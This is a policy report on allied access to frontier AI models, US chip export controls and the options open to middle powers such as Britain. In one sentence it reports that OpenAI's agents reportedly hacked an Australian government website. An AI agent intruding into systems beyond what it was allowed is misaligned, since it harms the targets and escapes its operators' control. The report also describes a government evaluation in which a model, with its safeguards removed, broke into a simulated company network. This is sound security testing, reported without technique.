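On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had the model. A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials feared the same would happen with future models, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia*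 (2026).

On 10 September, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it. Mythos 5.1 had by then been the newest version for nine days. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA would not get 5.1.

OpenAI was sharing more than Anthropic. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and that ENISA also received it. The restrictions in early September therefore did not apply to every strong American model. It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on its own initiative or because the government wanted it to, since the company reportedly gave AISI no explanation.

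On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

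Washington's stated reason was that it wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters summary of the report in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies", and that Washington had followed this policy with every new frontier model. AISI had tested several American models before release, so the official's claim can only mean that American agencies expected to go first, not that they had always kept allies out.

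The security argument for delay is reasonable for a model like Mythos, because a government that gets it first can find and repair weaknesses in its own networks before the tool spreads, and each additional tester adds some risk of a leak. The argument is less convincing for models that were already on sale. British customers could presumably use Opus 5.5 while Britain's official testers waited. Testers often need a version with fewer safeguards, which is more dangerous to share, but that risk could justify tighter security at AISI as easily as a delay.

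*The Anthropic episode*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that officials issued the June order out of concern about a safety problem, not as a deliberate attack on Europe, and used export control because they had no better legal tool. This explanation fits the events of June, when Americans lost the models too. It does not explain September's request, which put American testers ahead of foreign ones.

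Britain argues that testing should be shared because AI risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone. AISI has more money than any other government body that regularly tests frontier models, and an American developer found its work on Fable 5 useful. A second team may notice dangers that the first missed. Allies also run much of the same software as the United States, so leaving them unprepared could expose American companies and forces that connect to allied networks. These are good reasons to involve Britain early, though not necessarily on the same day as American agencies.

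AISI had little power to press its case. It is a directorate of Britain's science department and depends on voluntary agreements, because no British law requires a developer to submit a model. A developer can withhold one model without ending the relationship, and it has a strong reason to do so if its own government asks.

The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under the AI Act. The Commission said in the spring that it would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary once they took effect in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA got access a month after they took effect, but the law may not have been the reason, because the two sides had been negotiating since May. RUSI notes that developers hesitate to share models with the AI Office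 because it regulates them, whereas AISI can offer to help without threatening a fine.

A similar British law would help if a developer wanted to keep its model secret for commercial reasons. It would help much less against an American export order, because the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's. European rules also give the EU less influence over a model that a company offers only in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

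### Access since October

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. A Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit describes this as a reversal of American policy. Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long it would last, he said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

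The announcement left some doubt about how much access AISI had recovered. According to The Indian Express, Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so it was hard to judge what had been restored. Narayan based his confidence on conversations and announced no new legal guarantee.

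Better evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI confirmed that AISI had worked with a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out publicly in November. So AISI again had early access to at least this OpenAI model.

That access also lets Britain measure how well new models can break into computer networks. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and expected to use the test for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after five hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, and AISI reported that the test was "solved the first time we used it" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). Both Astra models succeeded in every completed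 run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mythos Preview, which had seemed exceptional in April, had been tested on a smaller, weakly defended network.

The simulation had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without their usual cyber safeguards, so the results do not show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps protect British networks, could use the results to guide organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre advised them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, repair weaknesses within hours instead of days, and practise recovering from an attack. AISI would probably have learned much less from the public version, which has stricter safeguards.

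By early December, neither Anthropic nor the British government had announced that AISI or any other allied body had access to Mythos 5.1. They may have arranged access privately, but the OpenAI results don't show whether they did.

### What allies lost, and what they kept

Public use, access to Mythos and AISI's testing changed at different times, as the table shows.

| Period in 2026 | Public use | Mythos for vetted organisations | AISI's early testing |
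|---|---|---|---|
| April to 11 June | Fable 5 available from 9 June | Britain from April; wider foreign access promised in June | Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 to 30 June | Fable 5 off worldwide | Mythos 5 off; approved American organisations regain it on 26 June | The order covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| September | Fable 5 available again | ENISA gets Mythos 5; Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States | GPT-6 Astra tested; Mythos 5.1 withheld; White House asks for a hold on new models |
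| From 12 October | No known general block | No announced foreign access to Mythos 5.1 | Google's and OpenAI's models tested |

Defence use followed a different course. On 22 September, the day OpenAI and Anthropic launched the models that AISI had reportedly not been allowed to test, Burnham announced the new British–American partnership on military AI and autonomy. American officials could therefore restrict British testing while the United States was agreeing to develop systems with British forces. Even American forces did not automatically get every leading American model, as the Pentagon had spent much of the year trying to remove Anthropic's products from its networks.

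There is no public evidence that either the June order or the September request interrupted a British military operation. The MOD gets most of its known American AI and data services from Google and Palantir, and the June order named only two Anthropic models. But the order's wording did not protect allied forces. A British unit that depended on Fable 5 for planning would have lost access on 12 June and waited almost three weeks to get it back. A model already installed on a disconnected British network would have kept running.

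Even short delays in access can matter. If the best American models are six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones, an ally that waits three months for each new American model loses between a third and a half of that lead before it begins testing. ENISA waited that long for Mythos 5, and by then American organisations already had its successor.

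## Who gets the chips, and on what conditions?

An ally that runs models on its own machines doesn't have to wait for an American company to grant it access, but it still needs chips, and American rules limit who can buy the best ones. The United States designs those chips but cannot make them without its allies, so it needs their help to keep the technology from China.

### From design to data centre

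Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most AI developers want. The specialised software for laying out a chip's billions of transistors also comes mainly from American companies. One of them, Cadence, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales of such software to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university, and paid about $213 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

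The design then goes to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints it onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser patterns, although a factory can use them to make finer patterns by exposing the same wafer several times. Other steps need tools from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

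An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor to feed it data quickly. The South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes the rest. Once the processor and memory are joined, a manufacturer builds them into servers, which a data-centre operator installs.

| Step | Main companies | What US partners could withhold |
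|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | Processor designs from Arm, a British company with a Japanese majority owner |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Dutch and Japanese machines, parts and repairs |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Nearly all production of leading AI chips |
| Memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| Data centre | Mostly American cloud companies | Land, electricity and planning permission |

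The Netherlands could hardly stop supplying TSMC without ruining ASML, its most valuable company. An ally can much more easily refuse to join new restrictions on China, because refusing preserves its sales. Washington can respond with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The rule can cover ASML's machines because their light sources come from Cymer, in California. In December 2024 the United States used the rule to stop Korean companies selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

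China has leverage too, because it dominates the supply of some materials that Western manufacturers need. In July 2025 the United States dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume export licences for rare-earth magnets.

### From denial to sales

Until 2022, Washington mostly restricted specific Chinese companies, such as Huawei. In October 2022, it began to restrict exports of powerful chips to all of China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes three layers of controls, which cover the chips, the software and machines for making them, and the components China would need to build its own machines.

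Nvidia responded by designing chips just under the limits. It slowed the connection between its processors from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for one of its models. A year later the Commerce Department tightened the rules to measure total processing performance, which is the number of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia then produced the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory. The December 2024 update added high-bandwidth memory to the controls on China, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

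In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which applied chip export controls worldwide and divided countries into three tiers. Britain was one of 18 close partners that could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries faced a limit on the total computing power they could import, with easier terms for approved data centres. Officials hoped this limit would stop China from getting computing power through third countries. China, Russia and North Korea were in the bottom tier, where licence applications would probably be refused. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

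The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department complained that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Poland and Switzerland were among the countries in the middle tier.

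Trump's officials preferred to sell partners as much American technology as possible. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting complete systems, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries that join "America's AI alliance". An executive order that month directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose such packages. A country that buys a complete American system has less reason to buy from Huawei, but it depends on American suppliers for every part of that system.

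The administration applied some of the same reasoning to China. In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell the H20 there in return for 15% of the proceeds. This raised the question of whether the payment was an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could also buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that shutting American companies out of China would only help their Chinese competitors.

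In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to American customers, and sales could not delay American orders. Buyers had to keep out unauthorised users, including remote ones. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the country first, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them.

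Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, so one US department was licensing sales to companies that another considered part of China's military-industrial system.

Beijing was also an obstacle. It restricted imports of the H200 to push companies towards Chinese chips, and about 600,000 of the American chips were held in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without saying why or for how long. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts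 those sales at about 2% of the company's revenue, so Nvidia could afford to lose them.

### The crackdown of November 2026

Nvidia made that decision during a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. According to the roundup, she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and is under scrutiny over whether it diverted some to China. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules. The roundup says Huang returned to his job 11 days later, but that the scandal gave both parties in Congress a reason to pass stricter laws.

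On 16 November the administration published a rule to close the biggest gap in the controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, mostly in South-East Asia. Unusually, the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already publicly complained that four agencies wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and Commerce did not.

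The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 16,000 units each. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between connected sites. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer who rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social media users are exempt.

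Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the chips are for American companies. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need one, except for deals between approved parties. The same document formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after officials stopped enforcing it.

This approach has a firmer legal basis than the June order on Anthropic's models because officials control the chips and attach conditions to their use, rather than treating an online service as an export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the conditions can also apply to chips already installed abroad. A data centre needs American permission if it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit.

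Congress wants to prevent future presidents from changing much of this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law.

| Measure | Main effect | Position on 4 December 2026 |
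|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | Chinese buyers may apply for H200-class chips | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| November 2026 rule | Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | In force; public comments until 19 January |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for China for at least 18 months | Cleared for the defence bill |
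| Chip Security Act | Makers must be able to track advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Allies must match American controls on chipmaking machines | Cleared for the defence bill |

Under the Chip Security Act, tracking could rely on inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. In the third method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures the delay before the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not appear to be near a server in Singapore, because the round trip would take nearly 40 milliseconds.

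The chip industry's association called tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. But Nvidia, a member, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could be done, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its tracking software. Tracking should make smuggling harder, but it can't show who is using a chip over the internet, so the November rule also requires checks on customers.

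The MATCH Act worries allies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not repair machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron may. The Senate's version would give allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, with a possible 90-day extension. If they miss the deadline, the Commerce Department itself would have to restrict the foreign companies' equipment. The version introduced in April would have barred sales of ASML's better DUV machines to anyone in China, and it named five companies for stricter treatment, including Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

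Tom Berendsen, the Dutch foreign minister, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government wanted to make sure the act would not pass. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, down from 29% in 2025, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. The Dutch did not stop the act, but a late change would let foreign companies repair restricted machines with American permission instead of banning the repairs outright. The change is a concession only if officials grant that permission.

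### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute usually convert every chip into the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million, with a 90% chance that it is between 1.8 and 4.8 million. The 2.8 million is 14% of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers have produced. Most of China's compute comes from Chinese-made chips or chips rented abroad, and the November rule threatens access to the rented ones.

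Smuggling has also been an important source of chips for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents in indictments and press investigations up to the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, it estimates 660,000, about a third of the compute in China at the time, though the plausible range runs up to 1.6 million. Trade records give some support for large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Goods passing through a port can cause a mismatch without any smuggling, but probably not one this large in a product under export control.

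Legal imports were large until recently. According to one set of Chinese figures, 2.2 million Nvidia chips reached the country in 2025, making up 55% of the market, compared with 812,000 from Huawei. The investment bank Bernstein puts Nvidia's share at 40%. The market research firm TrendForce now expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the high-end AI chips sold in China in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). A year earlier, TrendForce had expected about half.

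Chinese chipmakers can hold a large share of their home market and still have a small output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from its AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its last quarter alone.

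Memory is Huawei's main constraint. The company has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and with only Chinese memory its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Chinese supply may be improving. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. Freedom Bunker's *The Memory Blockade Springs A Leak* (2026) then relayed a report by the bank Morgan Stanley that the memory maker CXMT had begun mass production that month, with only about 40% of its output usable. The two accounts may differ mainly over when a trial run becomes mass production.

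The shortage of compute matters much more for training a frontier model than for most of what the PLA has asked companies to build. A few servers can run an open-weight model on a military network, and target-recognition software needs even less. The export controls therefore affect the PLA mostly by making the commercial models it uses weaker than they would otherwise be. They do little to stop it from using models that already exist.

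### Slower progress or faster self-reliance?

The best evidence that controls slow China comes from its chip factories. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to make AI chips by pushing DUV machines to their limits. Industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) estimate that only about 40% of these chips work, compared with a usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output. An analyst at Bernstein thinks Chinese companies can't shrink their transistors any further with the tools they have. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030.

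Opponents answer that the controls have given Chinese toolmakers customers who used to buy abroad. Local companies supplied under a tenth of the chipmaking tools sold in China in 2021 and now supply more than a quarter. Lost sales also leave ASML and its American and Japanese counterparts with less to spend on research. ASML's finance chief makes this argument too and has an obvious interest in it, but the shift to local tools is measurable and has been fast.

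Some of the evidence that export controls push China toward self-reliance is weaker than it looks. CXMT doubled its share of world sales of ordinary memory to 10% in a year, but as late as September 2025 it was not on the American blacklist and could buy American tools. Its growth is better evidence of what a Chinese company can do with foreign equipment than of what controls force it to invent. In 2014, eight years before the first broad controls, Beijing had already announced its goal of a complete chip industry. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Selling China more chips therefore seems unlikely to have persuaded it to stop making its own.

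So the controls have probably set China back several years in AI chips, while speeding up its work on the machines that make them. Whether they were worthwhile depends on how soon China's new toolmakers can replace ASML, and they aren't close to replacing its best machines yet. The case for the MATCH Act is less clear than the case for the chip controls. Chinese factories have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to 340 or more by one estimate, so a ban on new ones would come late. Stopping repairs would do more damage to advanced production, but Congress has softened that part of the bill. A wide ban would also limit the supply of older chips for cars and appliances, and China makes about two-thirds of those in one common size.

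### What Britain hosts and what it controls

British access to chips has never been in much doubt. The country was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule does not require a licence for ordinary exports to Britain. Its difficulty is that it has few chips and that American companies will control many of the new ones.

The United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It promised cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the same time. The deal was a memorandum with no legal force, and its text made it dependent on progress in wider trade talks. In December 2025 Washington suspended it, reportedly out of frustration with Britain's digital services tax and food standards, and so used a technology agreement to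 put pressure on Britain in unrelated trade disputes.

The companies' plans did not formally depend on the deal, but some also had problems. Under Stargate UK, OpenAI planned to use up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in Britain from early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. It paused the project in April 2026, citing the cost of energy and regulation. The British company Nscale plans to install 23,040 of Nvidia's newer chips at Loughton, in Essex, mainly for Microsoft's cloud service.

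Britain has a very small share of the world's AI compute, since about nine-tenths is in the United States and China and Britain has only part of the rest. Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. That is about 0.03% of the 20 million produced worldwide. The finished Loughton site would add 0.3% of today's total if each of its chips does the work of two and a half H100s, but the total will have grown by the time it opens.

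A data centre in Britain brings construction work and tax revenue, and British courts have power over the building. But Microsoft will decide which customers use the chips at Loughton, and it must obey American export and sanctions law wherever its machines are. Ministers could try to take over the site in an emergency, but they would still need Microsoft's software and administrators, or time to replace both.

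American rules now also apply to chips after they are exported. A British operator that wanted to rent more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power to a Chinese company would need Washington's permission, even if it owned the chips outright. British ministers may agree with that restriction, but they didn't make it and can't waive it. Nvidia's tracking requirement would presumably cover companies like Nscale, and Nvidia's software can report where processors are for American government audits. That could be awkward if a British intelligence agency were a customer of such a company. But the Chip Security Act doesn't require a way to switch chips off, so machines that Britain already owns should keep running through a dispute with Washington.

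Isambard-AI gives the government much more control because public bodies own it and decide who gets time on it, as they did for Cosine's Lumen Sovereign model. It is tiny compared with the American clusters, but it has about seven times the computing power that a Chinese company can now rent without a US licence. That is plenty for training the specialised military models that Britain can hope to build.

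## Why do middle powers want a say in AI development, and how can they get one?

Britain depends on American models and chips, as middle powers typically do. Middle powers are states with real economic or military weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI, and none of them has a developer at the frontier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, use a Californian law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to train a model and report that even France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below it.

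### Four reasons, and how well they hold up

Middle powers want a say most immediately because they fear being cut off from advanced AI models. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that American developers and officials have three reasons to serve Americans first: rivals copy models through distillation, criminals misuse them, and there may not be enough computing power for everybody. The September restrictions support his argument better than the June shutdown of Fable 5, which also affected Americans. Buying from China would not remove the risk. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open ones.

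Governments also fear harm from models that they did not build and cannot inspect. A cyberattack in November forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools (Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). Nobody has yet identified the attackers. In September, according to War on the Rocks, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI's agents had reportedly hacked an Australian government website.

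This reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on forecasts of the economy or American intentions. Yet most middle powers have done little about it in law. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions and found that only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

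The economic argument is more speculative. Leicht expects a country without frontier AI to face cheaper foreign competitors and lost jobs, while the United States collects the tax on AI companies' profits. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output after superintelligence. Nothing in present economic data resembles this, and Leicht thinks middle powers would keep growing but fall behind in relative terms. He also told the podcast 80,000 Hours in June that a research lead of a few months may hardly matter when a new product takes 24 months to leave the factory. The loss could still become large if AI also speeds up manufacturing, but nobody can estimate it well yet.

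Finally, governments want to shape the rules before they are settled. At the G20 summit of November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI with human oversight and a ban on its use for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (The Telegraph India's *Modi urges global AI compact at G20 to curb misuse*). The history of telecoms shows why timing matters. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts how Huawei equipped much of the world's networks and then gained a leading position in 5G patents. The United States has spent six years removing Chinese equipment from its rural networks, at an approved cost of $4.98 billion, and has not finished. But Huawei gained its influence by supplying something other countries needed, so a government that supplies nothing may gain very little from joining summits early.

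### Five strategies

Many of these governments say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run and change without another state's permission. They disagree about how much of it must be built at home. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on the United States and China as unavoidable and recommends ways to gain more control despite it. The table compares five strategies, with rough costs and timelines.

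| Strategy | Cost | Time | What it secures | What the country still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying close to Washington | Land, electricity and some freedom of action | About two years for a large data centre | American frontier models, while Washington agrees | A way to overrule an American export order |
| Building a national model | Probably billions of dollars | Several years | A weaker model under national control | Its own chips |
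| Pooling resources | About $500 billion for a frontier model | At least four years | A shared frontier model, if the project works | Independence from American chips |
| Trading on something scarce | Little, for a country that already has it | Ten years or more to build up a new speciality | Bargaining power | A guarantee that it stays scarce |
| Running open-weight models | Chips and staff | Days to months | A copy that nobody can recall | Control over the next version |

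Most countries combine several of these approaches. Japan, for instance, buys American chips and cloud services, pays for Japanese-language models, and lets some of those models use Chinese weights.

### Staying close to Washington

Leicht's preferred deal would trade data centres for access. An ally offers an American AI company land, power and fast planning permission, and the company promises in writing that the ally's customers will get each new model at the same time as American customers. Leicht thinks about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal, because a slower project gives the company little reason to build abroad.

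He would rather allies signed agreements with companies than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a deal, as it did with Britain over food standards. A company that depends on a data centre in Norway or Japan also has a reason to lobby for that country in Washington.

Leicht knows of no deal that contains such a promise yet, and it would cover only ordinary commercial sales. For models that the US government restricts on security grounds, he expects that allies will have to meet American standards on cybersecurity and on ties to China. Tom Reed, who interviewed him, cited a Wired report that the government imposed the June controls partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials accused of Chinese links. If the report is right, a company's arrangement with an ally can help provoke the export order that the ally fears.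 Companies might prevent some export orders by lobbying, but they must obey any they receive.

The United Arab Emirates has taken this approach furthest. Chatham House says it aligned from a position of strength, using its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, and to gain access to advanced models. Leicht thinks it had little bargaining power and struggled even to get permission to import the chips. The November chip rule better supports Leicht's view, because it still restricts exports to the Emirates.

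### National models and their value

Mistral is France's main attempt at a national model. It still develops models but has expanded into renting out European computing capacity and hosting other developers' models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers. France therefore has a developer that foreign governments cannot easily give orders to, but one that still relies largely on American suppliers.

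South Korea gets more from its AI spending than most middle powers. Its government supports several groups of companies that compete to build Korean models. Epoch AI's list of notable models included eight from South Korea in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China, and another four South Korean models were added in the first half of 2026. These figures come from the Korean science ministry, and a model on the list isn't necessarily at the frontier. Still, no other middle power in the Brookings analysis has a comparable record.

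Critics consider national models poor value. Leicht warns that governments will protect a weak national champion with "buy domestic" rules, which deprive other businesses of better tools and make them less competitive. Those businesses then ask for protection too. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, he and Dean Ball argue that middle powers should concentrate on using AI well, because that is the race they can still win. Cheap Chinese models strengthen this case because anyone can download them and they do most of what a second-rate national model could do.

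Supporters can reply that states buy many things as insurance, such as warplanes, without expecting a profit. Leicht accepts this argument for a true frontier model. He says that if the frontier matters as much as some people expect, and the United States proves unreliable, every strategy except building one is a bet. A national project costing a few billion dollars can produce a model that works well in the national language, or one that a defence ministry can run on a secret network, but it does not provide that insurance. Both models are sensible purchases if the government doesn't force them on companies that need something better.

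### Pooling resources

Leicht estimates, in what he calls educated guesses, that a joint frontier laboratory would cost about $500 billion over four years and need some three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, more computing power than China is thought to have in total. He expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. Five American companies together expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, so $125 billion a year is a plausible sum for a group of rich countries.

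Politics is the bigger problem. Britain, Japan and South Korea still value their separate relationships with Washington and would probably stay out at first. The project would also need American chips and coding agents from its first day, and the US government could withhold both. Leicht, who designed the plan, expects nobody to carry it out.

Canada is one of the likelier founders. Its government backs Cohere, but the company is too small to reach the frontier. Leicht would start with Canada and as much of Europe as would join. This group would have research talent, and could use the Dutch chipmaking machines as a bargaining tool. Without Japan and South Korea, it would lack most of the world's high-bandwidth memory.

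Brookings proposes a more modest joint effort in industrial AI, for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence maintenance. Buyers in these sectors care who controls a system and may refuse a Chinese one however low its price. The effort would start with Noetra, a Japanese project that 44 companies and organisations have invested in. Noetra plans to build a general model around 2028 and a model for robots around 2030, using roughly 27,500 Nvidia chips. Even this more modest effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years. By comparison, the EU's current tender for up to seven large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money, and the EU hopes investors will add €20 billion. The first centres should open in mid-2028.

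Public purchasing could supply some of the rest. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and a firm promise to spend part of that on jointly built systems would let the companies building them borrow against future sales. Airbus grew this way, with binding early orders and a single company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. The comparison is a good argument for giving one body both the money and the responsibility. It gives less support for focusing on industrial AI, because China already installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots.

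### Trading on something scarce

Some countries already own a part of the supply chain that the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, and South Korea has memory chips. Others can offer sites and electricity, as Norway does, or share data, as Ukraine has done with Britain.

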